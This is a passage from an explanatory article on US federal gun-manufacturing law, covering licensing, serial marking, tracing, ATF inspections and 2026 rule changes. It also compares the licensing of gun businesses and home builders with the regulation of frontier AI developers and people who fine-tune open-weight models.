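# Gun manufacturing rules in the United States, the freedom to make guns at home, and what they suggest for AI developers

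## The basic law of making guns, and why it is compared with AI

Federal rules on making guns in the United States depend mostly on whether the maker is running a business. A business needs a federal licence and must put a serial number on every gun, record where each one goes and let inspectors onto its premises. Someone who builds an ordinary rifle at home for personal use needs no licence and has none of these federal duties, though some states have added rules for home makers.

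The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs this system. It grants licences, inspects businesses, traces guns that police recover and writes the detailed regulations. The authority formally belongs to the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, but ATF explains in a 2026 rulemaking document that Congress and the Attorney General have delegated it to the bureau. A 2002 law moved ATF's functions from the Treasury to Justice, though ATF notes that some provisions still name the Treasury secretary. The Treasury's earlier role makes sense because the first of the two main federal gun statutes took the form of a tax.

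Congress writes the statutes, and ATF writes regulations that define their terms. The regulations change far more often than the statutes. In 2026, for example, ATF proposed to repeal a 2024 regulation on who counts as a gun dealer. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* explains that unlicensed dealing would still be a crime after the repeal, because the statute prohibits it.

### Two statutes

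Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after the gang violence of Prohibition. It covers weapons that Congress thought especially dangerous: machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a catch-all class of unusual concealable guns like pen guns and umbrella guns. According to Diaz (2026) in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, the Act required owners to register these weapons and put a $200 tax on making or transferring one, which was a lot of money in 1934.

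The tax applied to making these weapons as well as selling them. A person who wanted to build a silencer at home for personal use still had to deal with the federal government first. So for this small class of weapons, federal law did regulate making, regardless of who made them or why.

Much of that no longer applies. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled guns and the catch-all class. Gun-rights groups and several states then sued, arguing that Congress had passed the registration rules under its power to tax, so without a tax the rules had no legal basis. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, agreed. His ruling bound only the parties to the case, but the Justice Department chose not to appeal, and on 9 October it stopped enforcing registration for these weapons across most of the country, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't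 enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Registration is still required for machine guns and destructive devices, and for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require people to go through the federal process. Buyers everywhere must still fill in the standard purchase form and pass a background check. The change rests on one trial judge's decision and an enforcement policy, which a later administration could reverse without Congress.

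The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary rifles, shotguns, pistols and revolvers, which make up nearly all of the market. Anyone engaged in the business of manufacturing, importing or dealing in firearms must have a licence from ATF, and the duties come with the licence. For example, eCFR's *Subpart H—Records*, part of the government's online copy of the rules, requires "each licensed manufacturer" to record each gun it makes and sells. Someone who has no licence and doesn't need one doesn't have to keep these records.

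The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 amended the 1968 law. It defined what it means to be "engaged in the business" of making or selling guns, limited routine inspections to about one a year, and banned private ownership of machine guns that nobody had lawfully owned before 19 May 1986.

That last change made the rules for machine guns the opposite of those for ordinary guns. A business that makes ordinary rifles has duties that a private person doesn't. But a private person may not make a new machine gun at all, while a qualified business may make one for certain purposes, such as supplying government agencies. ATF proposed simpler procedures for such businesses in May 2026, as the law-firm alert *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (2026) describes. Gun owners are contesting the ban in court. In *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), the Fifth Circuit,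 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted 9 to 8 against sending one such challenge straight to its full bench.

### The one part that counts as a gun

Federal law treats one of a gun's dozens of parts, the frame or receiver, as the gun itself. This part is the body that houses the main firing parts, called the frame on a handgun and the receiver on a rifle or shotgun, and it carries the serial number. A bare receiver is legally a firearm even if it cannot fire a shot, while a barrel, stock or trigger sold separately is not.

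An earlier federal statute had covered "any part or parts" of a firearm. According to a March 1965 passage in the Congressional Record, which ATF quoted in a 2021 proposed rule, treating each small part as a weapon had proved impractical, so the new bill would replace those words with "frame or receiver". According to the proposed rule, a company that makes only frames or receivers needs the same kind of licence as one that makes finished guns.

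Regulating only one part makes the system easier to run, because ATF does not have to track every spring and screw, and most buyers of spare parts never have to fill out a form. It also makes the controls depend on that one part. Anyone who can get a working receiver outside the licensed trade can buy the rest of the gun freely, and so have a complete gun with no serial number, sales record or background check.

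The 1968 Act does not say in any detail how finished a piece of metal or plastic must be before it becomes a receiver. ATF rewrote its definition in 2022 to cover some unfinished parts and some kits. ATF (2022) said the aim was proper marking, record-keeping and traceability for guns that pass through licensed businesses. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by 7 to 2, finding that the Act gave ATF the power to issue it. But in August 2026 a Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, held parts of the rule unconstitutional, partly because its test left people guessing about when a part becomes a firearm. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that his order protects one company and the members of one gun-rights group. Everyone else still has to follow the 2022 definition, which ATF was reviewing as of May 2026.

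### A licence for the business, and silence about the hobby

The Gun Control Act requires a licence of people engaged in the business of making guns, which means, roughly, making them as a regular trade with livelihood and profit as the main aim. Nobody else needs a licence under the Act to make a gun. The "home-maker exemption" refers to this lack of a requirement, since no clause of the Act grants a right to make guns at home.

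People may make guns at home without a federal licence because the Act is silent about home making. A written exemption would usually carry conditions, such as a yearly limit on the number of guns or a duty to notify someone. The federal licensing rule sets no such terms, and the government has no general list of the people who rely on it. But Congress never promised home makers anything in this Act, so a legislature could regulate them without first repealing a privilege. Home makers must also obey the rest of the criminal law. People whom federal law bars from having guns, such as felons, may not make one for themselves, and several kinds of weapon are banned or need approval.

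ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* covers guns made at home. It defines a privately made firearm as a gun, including a frame or receiver, that someone other than a licensed manufacturer completed, assembled or otherwise produced, and that did not get a licensed manufacturer's serial number when it was made. A maker who is not in the gun business does not have to add a serial number or register the gun. If a licensed dealer later acquires it, the dealer must mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. The marking requirement therefore applies only once the gun enters the licensed trade.

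Privately made firearms are popularly called "ghost guns" because police who find one often cannot learn where it came from. Tracing follows a serial number through business records to the first retail buyer, and a privately made gun may have neither a number nor records. ATF (2022) gave this as a main reason for its new rule. Between 2016 and 2021, police reported to ATF about 45,240 suspected privately made firearms from potential crime scenes, 692 of them in connection with homicides or attempted homicides. These figures count only suspected cases that police chose to report, and they do not distinguish a hobbyist's stolen gun from guns assembled in bulk to sell without a licence. ATF itself says that not all privately made guns are illegal.

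The licence requirement, the other half of the system, has also been challenged under the Constitution. Its defenders have usually argued that a rule for businesses doesn't affect the individual's right to keep and bear arms. A trial court in Louisiana accepted that argument in the case of a man on trial for conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected it and held that the Second Amendment covers the sale of guns as well as their possession. The government had conceded the point at oral argument. When a dissenting judge argued that the amendment doesn't cover sellers because it never mentions them, Judge James Ho replied that the First Amendment never mentions booksellers either.

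*Deare* did not strike down the licence. It sent the case back to the trial court, where the government must show, under the Supreme Court's current approach, that the requirement fits the country's history of regulating guns. The defendant was a dealer, but the same provision of the Act also requires manufacturers to have a licence, so the outcome is likely to matter to makers too. In those three states, at least, the government can no longer defend the licence merely by calling it commercial regulation.

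### The AI side

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Laws usually identify these companies by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin, and sometimes also by revenue. Many of them keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot practically recall the copies. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does, at a small share of the original cost. It can teach a model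 legal drafting or a dialect, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

AI has home builders too, although few people train a large model from nothing at home. Far more often they download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. A frontier developer has offices, lawyers and large computing bills, so a government can find it and require it to test its models, report accidents and admit inspectors. A student working on a home computer could not meet the same duties, and a regulator would struggle even to know that the student existed. Yet a downloaded model capable of serious harm can do the same harm whether or not its user is in business. American gun law has treated businesses and home builders differently for more than half a century, and cheap kits and 3D printers have strained that distinction for years, so people turn to it when they ask whether AI companies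 and home builders should face different rules.

People who compare AI with guns draw different lessons from gun law. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, an issue of a gun-rights newsletter, uses the comparison to argue against AI regulation. It grants that AI is dangerous but contends that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First, because the Second accepts that dangerous technology should be spread among many people. On that view, people should have rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI much as they do guns. Supporters of AI rules can reply that the United States requires gun manufacturers to hold a licence, put serial numbers on their products and admit inspectors, even though its constitution protects the right to bear arms. The newsletter passes over these requirements.

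## Getting a licence to manufacture guns

A gun maker must get a federal licence before starting if he will be "engaged in the business" of manufacturing firearms. The U.S. Code's *§ 921. Definitions* applies that phrase to a manufacturer who "devotes time, attention, and labor" to making firearms as a regular course of trade or business, and whose principal objective is livelihood and profit through selling or distributing the guns he makes. Manufacturing without a required licence is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years.

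Each part of the definition excludes some people. A hobbyist may spend every weekend making guns, but if he keeps them, he isn't doing it as a trade. Someone who sells one homemade gun hasn't made a regular business of it. The money also has to come from the guns, so a machinist who earns his living teaching gunsmithing doesn't become a manufacturer that way.

Whether a maker needs a licence depends more on intent than on results, so someone who sets out to earn a living and loses money still needs one. Under a companion definition, the seller's aim must be predominantly livelihood and financial gain, rather than, for example, improving or selling off a personal collection.

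Someone who repairs guns or fits special barrels and stocks to them for a living counts as a dealer and needs a dealer's licence. If he starts building complete rifles for sale, he is a manufacturer, even if he builds each one to a customer's order.

Congress did not set a number of guns at which a person needs a licence. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) describes the parallel test for dealers as "a standard, not a rule". It says that a person who sells two guns may need a licence if he means to keep buying and selling for profit, while a person who sells 50 may not if he is disposing of his own collection. Prosecutors must also prove that an unlicensed seller knew his conduct was unlawful, which gives some protection to people who misjudge whether they need a licence. The defendant in *Deare* also argued that the statutory wording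 is unconstitutionally vague, but the Fifth Circuit didn't decide that point.

### How the dealer's test moved away from the maker's

Until 2022, makers and dealers faced the same test of motive, which was "livelihood and profit". That year, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act replaced those words for dealers with "to predominantly earn a profit", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms Dealers Engaged in the Business* (2024). The law's sponsors wanted to cover people who repeatedly resold guns for profit, but perhaps not as their main living. Two senators later cited the gunman in Midland and Odessa, Texas, who was barred from having guns and had bought one from an unlicensed dealer.

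Congress did not change the definition for makers. So a person with a salaried job who regularly resells guns for profit needs a licence, while a person with the same job who makes a few guns for sale can still argue that he doesn't need one because livelihood isn't his objective. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because Congress never defined livelihood, and a second income might well count.

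The definition of a dealer also expressly excludes people who make occasional sales for a hobby or sell off a personal collection. The definition of a maker has no such exclusion, so a hobbyist who sells a homemade gun has to rely on the general wording about regular trade and motive to show that they don't need a licence.

In 2024 ATF wrote a regulation that widened the dealer's test further. It relied on rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a judge or official assumes until the other side offers evidence against them. ATF would presume that a person was in business if he repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them, or within a year if they were new or of the same make and model. Opening a business account to take repeated card payments for guns would count as a sign that he meant to earn a profit. None of the presumptions applied to makers. The regulation also excluded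 guns accumulated mainly for self-protection from the "personal collection" that people may sell without a licence.

Texas, three other states and several gun-rights groups sued immediately. In June 2024 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, blocked the rule for them, saying that its presumptions made gun owners prove their innocence. A Kansas judge refused a similar request the next month. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ruled in *Butler v. Bondi* (2025) that ATF had exceeded its authority. By then a new administration was reviewing the rule.

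In May 2026, ATF proposed withdrawing the presumptions. It argued that if they only required the seller to answer the facts that triggered them, they added nothing, because those facts were already enough to support a case, and that if courts instead read the rule as making the seller disprove the case, it relieved the government of its burden of proof. ATF also found no sign that its field offices had cited the presumptions in civil proceedings. Even without them, the same conduct could still serve as evidence that a seller was in business.

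ATF also argues that the rule failed to bring in more licensed dealers, but its figures only weakly support this. Applications for the ordinary dealer's licence fell from 7,445 in fiscal 2021 to 4,544 in 2023, before the rule existed, and then more slowly to 4,350 in 2024 and 4,160 in 2025. The courts blocked the rule in four states within weeks of its taking effect, and the figures don't show how many people would have applied without it. *Comment on Proposed Rule* (2026), by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, urged ATF to keep the presumptions as guidance for sellers and to carry out a credible cost-benefit analysis.

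On 12 June 2026, before ATF had replaced the 2024 rule, Kacsmaryk struck down the whole of it. *Final Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, bars ATF from applying the rule to anyone, including people who never sued. ATF asked him to leave parts of the rule in place. *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026), an account by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, reports that he refused on 13 August and criticised ATF's replacement for keeping some of the old language.

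ATF is appealing. *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026), published on a gun-rights site, quotes the bureau's director, Robert Cekada, as saying he wants to keep the definitions of "purchase" and "sale", the guidance for licensees who are closing down and the provision for estate auctioneers. Public comment on the proposal closed on 4 August, and in mid-October ATF was still reviewing the comments before issuing a final rule. Meanwhile, the wording Congress enacted in 2022 again applies to dealers.

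### Applying for the licence

A would-be manufacturer sends ATF a form with a photograph, fingerprints and a fee. The U.S. Code's *§ 923. Licensing* sets the fee at $50 a year to make ordinary guns, $10 to make ordinary ammunition, and $1,000 to make destructive devices or armour-piercing ammunition. A licence lasts three years, so an ordinary gun maker pays $150, while a new dealer pays $200. The manufacturer's licence also lets its holder sell guns from the same premises, so it may be better value for a small shop. A maker with two workshops pays the fee for each. ATF returns the fee if it denies the application, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 478.43 License fee not refundable* (2014), but a business that closes early gets no refund.

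Makers of machine guns and certain other specially regulated weapons also pay a yearly occupational tax. NRA-ILA (2003) gave the amount as $500 for businesses with gross revenue of up to $500,000. In April 2026 ATF proposed to clarify that a business owes this tax once for each activity at a location, however many licences it holds for that activity there, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization And Burden Reduction* (2026).

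There are few conditions for getting a licence. The applicant must be at least 21 and must not be barred by federal law from having guns. If the applicant is a company, the same bar applies to anyone with the power to direct its management and policies. The applicant must not have wilfully broken the Gun Control Act or its regulations, or have lied or hidden anything important in the application. The applicant must also have premises in a state and either do business from them or intend to start within a reasonable time.

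The applicant must also certify that state and local law allow the business at that address, that he will meet local requirements within 30 days of approval and before he begins work, and that he has told the chief local law enforcement officer about the application. A home workshop may not qualify, since many towns restrict businesses in residential areas. Congress also requires dealers to have gun locks or safes available for customers, and ATF (2021) explains that its regulations extend this duty to manufacturers who sell to the public.

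For a first licence, an ATF investigator normally interviews the applicant and visits the premises. The inspection includes checking who owns and runs the business, how it will secure its guns and whether it complies with state and local law. The investigator can also explain the record-keeping rules during the visit, which new licensees often find harder than the application.

ATF has 60 days from receiving the application to approve or deny it. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can ask a federal court to order a decision. If it denies the application, it must give its specific reasons in writing and hold a hearing on request. An applicant who loses the hearing has 60 days to appeal to a federal district court, which considers the case from scratch and may hear evidence that ATF never saw.

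Federal law says an application "shall be approved" if the applicant meets the conditions. ATF can't refuse an eligible applicant because an investigator thinks he will make a poor gunsmith or that the county already has enough gun makers. The applicant doesn't have to show any skill, training or insurance. Regulators in some other industries approve new products before sale, but ATF doesn't do this for the design of an ordinary rifle. The federal licence mainly establishes who the maker is and where he works, and puts him under duties that ATF can later enforce by revoking the licence.

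The licence covers only the address printed on it, except for sales at gun shows in the same state, and the holder can't transfer it. A sole trader who turns his shop into a new company must normally apply again. A maker who wants to move must tell ATF at least 30 days ahead and wait for an amended licence before working at the new address. ATF's 2026 proposals would count adjoining properties as one set of premises, which would help a workshop that occupies two neighbouring lots.

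### Tax, registration and the yearly report

Manufacturers also owe a federal excise tax of 10 per cent of the sale price on pistols and revolvers and 11 per cent on other guns. The Treasury collects it, and the money goes to wildlife conservation. A person who makes fewer than 50 guns in a calendar year is exempt. Once he makes the fiftieth, he owes tax on all of them.

Arms-export law requires businesses that make weapons on the United States Munitions List to register with the State Department and pay it a fee, even if they never export anything. Most ordinary rifles and pistols have been off that list since 2020, so the requirement mainly affects makers of machine guns and other military weapons. The Gun Control Act and the export rules both use the phrase "engage in the business", but under the export rules a single occasion of manufacturing is enough. ATF points out that the two sets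 of rules are separate, and a maker who has read only the Gun Control Act could easily get the export rules wrong.

Every licensed manufacturer must also report to ATF by 1 April each year how many guns of each type it made and exported in the previous calendar year, even if it made none. Official figures for American gun production come from these reports.

The United States had nearly 17,000 licensed gun manufacturers in 2020, up from about 2,200 in 2000, according to an ATF study published in 2022. Over the same period, yearly production rose from about 3.9 million guns to 11.3 million. Current output may be quite different, because these figures are old and 2020 was a year of unusually heavy gun buying. There are also fewer factories than licensed manufacturers, because many licence holders are small shops that make a few guns or mostly sell other companies' guns.

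Ordinary dealer's licences, by contrast, fell from 52,993 in fiscal 2021 to 46,072 in fiscal 2025, according to ATF. An earlier fall was much larger. According to SGB Online, a trade publication, all federal gun licences, including collectors', dropped from about 284,000 in 1993 to 109,000 in 2007, after Congress raised the dealer's fee from $10 a year to $200 for the first three years and tightened other rules. Many people had apparently held a licence without running much of a business, and a modest rise in cost and trouble was enough to make them give it up.

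### A machinist and his rifles

A machinist with a clean record and a full-time job, living in a state that adds no rules of its own, can make two ordinary rifles for himself without a licence. He doesn't need one because he isn't selling or distributing anything or trying to earn a living from the guns. His skill and use of professional machines make no difference.

A year later he sells one of the rifles to a neighbour. He still needs no licence, because one sale of a gun he made for his own use isn't a regular course of business. He hasn't become a dealer either, since he didn't buy the rifle to resell it. Federal law doesn't require him to run a background check, but he may not sell to someone he knows or has reason to believe is barred from having guns. If the buyer lived in another state, the sale would have to go through a licensed dealer.

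The answer could change if he had built the second rifle to sell it and told the neighbour that he could supply more. Courts have upheld convictions for unlicensed dealing based on a single sale where the seller showed that he was ready and able to sell more. Those cases concerned dealers, but a prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a maker.

Then word gets around, and he takes orders for sixty rifles a year. Now he needs a manufacturer's licence, because he is making guns regularly, for customers, to earn money by selling them. At $1,000 a rifle he would take in $60,000 a year, and few juries would call that a hobby, even if his job still pays the mortgage. He should have the licence before he starts on the orders. Waiting until the first delivery would be risky, because courts have held in dealing cases that the offence doesn't require a completed sale.

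His application costs $150, and ATF may take up to 60 days to decide it. If his workshop is in his garage, local planning rules may be the biggest obstacle. Once licensed, he must put a serial number on each rifle, keep records and allow inspections. At sixty rifles a year, he also owes excise tax, about $6,600 if the $1,000 price is before tax. He doesn't have to register with the State Department, because ordinary rifles are not on the Munitions List.

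If he cut back to forty rifles a year, he would no longer owe the excise tax but would still need the licence. At five or six a year, with his job paying the bills, lawyers could argue either way about whether he needs one. He could avoid the argument by paying the $150 for a licence and accepting the duties that come with it.

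## Serial numbers, records, inspections and tracing

A licensed machinist who makes sixty rifles a year has the same marking and record-keeping duties as a factory that makes hundreds of thousands. These duties let police find out who first bought a gun. The route of an ordinary 9 mm pistol from the factory to a police evidence room shows how these duties work together.

### From the factory to the buyer

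The factory must mark the pistol within seven days of finishing it or before shipping it, whichever comes first. ATF's *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers*, a section of the federal regulations, requires a serial number on the frame that the company has not used on any other gun. The frame must also carry the company's name, with either its city and state or a short form of its licence number. The model and calibre can go on the frame, the barrel or the slide. The serial number must be at least 1/16 inch high, and every mark must be at least 0.003 inch deep, slightly less than the thickness of a sheet of office paper.

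Different companies can use the same serial number, so police also need the maker's name to identify a gun. The number goes on the frame because owners can replace almost any other part. If the frame comes in several pieces, the company marks the piece that houses the main firing part, and the regulations allow a replacement for that piece only under narrow conditions. Grinding the number off is a federal crime, and forensic examiners can sometimes recover a stamped number from the distorted metal underneath. Makers of machine guns and other specially regulated weapons must mark them by the end of the next business day.

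The factory also has seven days to enter the pistol in its records. ATF's *Records maintained by manufacturers* lists the required details: the type, model, calibre, serial number and date of manufacture. When the factory sells the pistol to a wholesaler, it has another seven days to add the date and the wholesaler's name and licence number. The wholesaler makes similar entries when the pistol arrives and when it goes on to a shop, and the shop does the same. Each business therefore knows only where it got the gun and where it sent it.

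At the shop, the buyer fills in the federal Form 4473 with his name, address, and date and place of birth. The dealer checks his identification, runs a background check and notes the result on the form, which stays in the shop. ATF doesn't normally get a copy. But if a dealer sells two or more handguns to the same person within five business days, he must report it to ATF, because the buyer may be acting for someone else.

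Federal record-keeping usually stops with this sale. If the buyer later sells the pistol to a neighbour in the same state, federal law doesn't require either of them to record it, though some states require such sales to go through a dealer. A licensed business that discovers a gun has been lost or stolen must tell ATF and the local police within 48 hours, and ATF may then visit to work out which guns are missing. ATF made 495 such visits in fiscal 2025, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. Federal law doesn't require private owners to report lost or stolen guns.

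### How a trace works

If police find the pistol at the scene of a shooting four years later, they send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only body authorised to trace guns for police forces. The Center contacts the factory, which looks up the number and names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the form with the buyer's name on it. The Gun Control Act gives each business at most 24 hours to answer.

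ATF has to go from business to business because Congress has forbidden it to keep a central list. Since fiscal 1979, spending laws have barred ATF from using its budget to centralise licensees' records, and Congress made that bar permanent in fiscal 2012. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 separately prohibits a federal registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales. So ATF can't look up a person's name to see which ordinary guns he owns.

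ATF does hold the records of closed businesses, because a licensee who shuts down must send them to ATF within 30 days unless another licensee takes over the business. According to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), the Center held about 1.3 billion images of these records in June 2025 and was receiving 6.8 million more records a month. Its staff can't search them by a buyer's name. Steve Dettelbach, ATF's director under President Biden, told Congress that ATF was probably the only Adobe Acrobat user paying extra for a version that can't search, according to the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. Congress's auditors found in 2016 that this collection of images complied with the ban on centralised records, but they also found lapses in other ATF systems.

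The Center ran 614,995 traces in fiscal 2024 and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them, about three-quarters, up from about 60 per cent in fiscal 2014. A trace can fail because someone has removed the serial number, an officer has copied it wrongly, or a business has lost its records. It can also fail because the gun never had a number, as with some guns made before the 1968 Act and some home-made guns.

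A successful trace usually ends with the first retail buyer, who is often not the person police are looking for. Of the 2.3 million guns that ATF traced from crime scenes between 2017 and 2023, police found 87 per cent with someone other than the first buyer, according to ProPublica. That buyer may have sold the gun honestly, had it stolen or bought it for a criminal. Investigators look for clues in the "time to crime", the gap between a gun's last known sale and its recovery by police. For guns traced between 2017 and 2021, the median gap was 1,293 days, about three and a half years. The share of guns recovered within a year of sale rose from 19.3 per cent in 2017 to 32.3 per cent in 2021. Some of that rise may reflect the surge in gun buying in 2020, which put many more new guns into circulation.

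A very short time between a gun's sale and its use in a crime can expose a trafficking ring. In 2021 someone shot and killed 25-year-old Tylon Hardy in Middletown, Connecticut. Investigators traced the pistol to a shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, which had sold it six days earlier, and the shop's camera had filmed the buyer making a phone call outside. Federal prosecutors charged four people. The ringleader had used other people to buy more than 100 guns, ten of which turned up at crime scenes in Connecticut and New Jersey. A court sentenced him to more than ten years in prison.

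### The proposal to discard old records

ATF can trace a gun only if someone still has the records. Until 1985, licensees had to keep all their sales records for as long as they stayed in business. From 1985, they could discard sales records after 20 years, but in 2022 ATF restored the earlier rule. In May 2026, it proposed cutting the period again, to either 20 or 30 years. For the first time, it would also destroy records from closed businesses, 20 or 30 years after receiving them. Manufacturers would have to keep their records of the guns they made permanently, but they could discard old records of where those guns went.

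ATF argues that old records matter less each year. Records up to 20 years old were enough for 73 per cent of successful traces in fiscal 2014, 82 per cent in 2019 and 89 per cent in 2024. The agency also says that old guns are more likely to have changed hands privately, that storage costs licensees money, and that a smaller archive would ease fears of a hidden registry.

The percentages changed mainly because police traced many more newer guns. The number of successful traces that needed records over 20 years old fell only from 56,620 in 2014 to 49,920 in 2024. ATF's table gives 24,885 for 2025, but the totals in its text imply 50,972. The table's number matches the one for the first half of fiscal 2026. ATF says that keeping records for 30 years instead of 20 would have allowed almost 10,000 more successful traces in 2024. Its table implies about 20,500, and ATF's estimate is lower because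 it leaves out records between 20 and 25 years old.

Nearly all successful traces that use records over 20 years old depend on closed businesses' records. In 2024, 48,319 traces used closed businesses' records of that age, almost as many as the 49,920 successful traces that used records that old from any source. Letting open shops discard old forms would therefore cause few traces to fail at first. In fiscal 2021, when shops could still discard them, only 1,349 of 528,058 traces failed because a shop had done so. More would fail later, because a shop that had discarded its old forms couldn't hand them over when it closed.

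Destroying ATF's own images would prevent more traces, but gradually, because the 20 or 30 years would run from the day ATF received the records. If a shop sold a gun in 1995 and closed in 2015, ATF would keep the record until 2035 under the shorter option. In the first year, police would therefore lose fewer than the 50,000 traces a year that now use old records, though most of those traces would eventually be at risk.

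Groups on both sides object to the proposal. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* on a site run by Everytown, points out that ATF gave cheaper storage and longer-lasting guns as reasons for permanent records in 2022 and hasn't explained why they no longer apply. In its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), Everytown asks ATF not to let licensees destroy millions of records. According to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026), Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, calls the proposal a "step in the right direction" but inadequate, because the group considers the government's long-term storage of sales records a registry in practice.

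Public comment closed on 4 August 2026. The House Oversight Committee has since held a hearing on the subject, which Knighton (2026) covered on 20 November in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*. ATF doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by then, so the permanent duty still applies.

### How often ATF inspects

ATF may make one routine check of a licensee's records without a warrant in any twelve months, a limit set in 1986. It can return at any time to trace a particular gun in a criminal investigation, and it can ask a court for a warrant if it has reasonable cause to think the licensee has broken the law. In a full inspection, the inspector interviews the people in charge, counts the guns and compares them with the records, and reads the sales forms. If a gun listed in the records is missing from stock, it may have been stolen or sold off the books,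 or the records may contain a clerical error.

ATF usually inspects licensees far less often than the law allows. Its goal is to inspect each one every three years, but it made 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025. It had 127,739 licensees, or about 77,800 excluding collectors, whom it seldom inspects. At that rate, inspecting each of those 77,800 once would take about nine years. Inspecting them all within three years would take roughly 26,000 inspections a year.

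The shortfall goes back at least two decades. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, reported in 2004 that inspections were infrequent and inconsistent, and in 2013 that ATF was still missing its targets. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) found 2,275 active licensees whom ATF hadn't inspected for more than ten years. Only a third of the 55,239 businesses first licensed between October 2010 and February 2022 had received a compliance inspection by the end of that period. ATF blames a lack of staff. It had 857 inspectors in fiscal 2024 and 722 a year later, after many took early retirement. ProPublica reports that in late summer 2025 ATF also told inspectors to spend at least six hours a week on immigration work.

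ATF does much better at inspecting explosives businesses, using the same inspectors. Congress requires an inspection of every explosives licensee at least once every three years, and in fiscal 2025 ATF made 3,304 inspections for 8,955 licensees and permit holders, enough to keep to that schedule. ATF set the three-year goal for gun businesses itself, so it is likely to cut those inspections first when it is short of staff.

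ATF can't visit every business, so it tries to pick the ones most likely to cause trouble. Each of its 25 field divisions chooses four a year for a mandatory visit, using signs such as the number of crime guns traced to a shop. The inspector general found that ATF had missed 9 per cent of these visits between fiscal 2018 and 2021. ATF also skipped 56 per cent of its planned return visits to businesses where it had found serious problems.

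### What inspectors find

Inspectors found no violations in 4,604 inspections in fiscal 2025, more than half of the total. In most of the others, they found faulty paperwork. They recorded 40,763 failures to keep accurate, complete or timely records of guns coming in and going out, 31,006 failures to complete forms properly and 23,415 failures to obtain a completed Form 4473. One inspection can produce hundreds of violations, because a shop may make the same mistake on every form.

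*Inspection Reports by Violation*, a database from The Trace, a non-profit newsroom that covers guns, counts how many inspections cited each rule, so one shop with many violations can't skew the figures. Missing or incomplete sales forms appear in 1,137 inspections, failures to run or complete a background check in 329, and sales to people barred from having guns in 180. Among the manufacturers' duties, inaccurate records of guns made or acquired appear in 171 inspections, and missing serial numbers in only seven. Four inspections cited a failure to answer a trace request, and 49 cited a failure to report a theft or loss properly.

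The Trace cites ATF as its source. The reports probably became public through freedom-of-information law, since Brady, a gun-control group, obtained more than 50,000 pages of ATF inspection data through requests and lawsuits. The reports aren't a random sample of gun businesses, and the database doesn't give the total number of inspections. It can therefore show that bad paperwork is more common than illegal sales, but not how many dealers have either problem.

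If a clerk writes even one wrong digit in a serial number, a trace may stop at that shop. A missing form may be due to carelessness, or it may hide a sale to someone who would have failed the background check. Inspectors often can't tell the difference from the records alone, which is one reason dealers and gun-control groups disagree so strongly about penalties.

### From a warning to revocation

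ATF's mildest response to violations is a written report that lists them and explains how to correct them. The next steps up are a warning letter, which mentions possible revocation, and a warning conference, where the licensee must meet ATF officials in person. ATF can then revoke the licence or refuse to renew it, but only for a wilful violation of the Gun Control Act. It sometimes agrees to a settlement instead, under which the business may close temporarily or accept extra inspections.

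Courts generally treat a violation as wilful if the licensee knew the rule and purposely disregarded it or was plainly indifferent to it. Earlier warnings help ATF prove wilfulness. In 2023 it revoked the licence of Chambered Group, a shop near Phoenix, after four inspections in five years found many violations. The shop sued, but a federal judge, Steven Logan, sided with ATF because the shop had repeatedly broken the same rules despite several chances to improve. Licensees who lose their licences can ask for a hearing at ATF and then appeal to a federal district court.

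For many years ATF revoked very few licences. The inspector general counted 111,077 compliance inspections between October 2010 and February 2022, of which 589, or 0.53 per cent, led inspectors to recommend revocation. The auditors found no clear pattern in which violations led to that recommendation. They also found 214 licensees who had repeatedly sold guns to barred people. ATF had recommended revocation for only 15 of them, although its policy pointed to revocation for such repeat violations. The auditors didn't know the circumstances of each case, and some of those sales may not have been wilful.

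### Zero tolerance and its repeal

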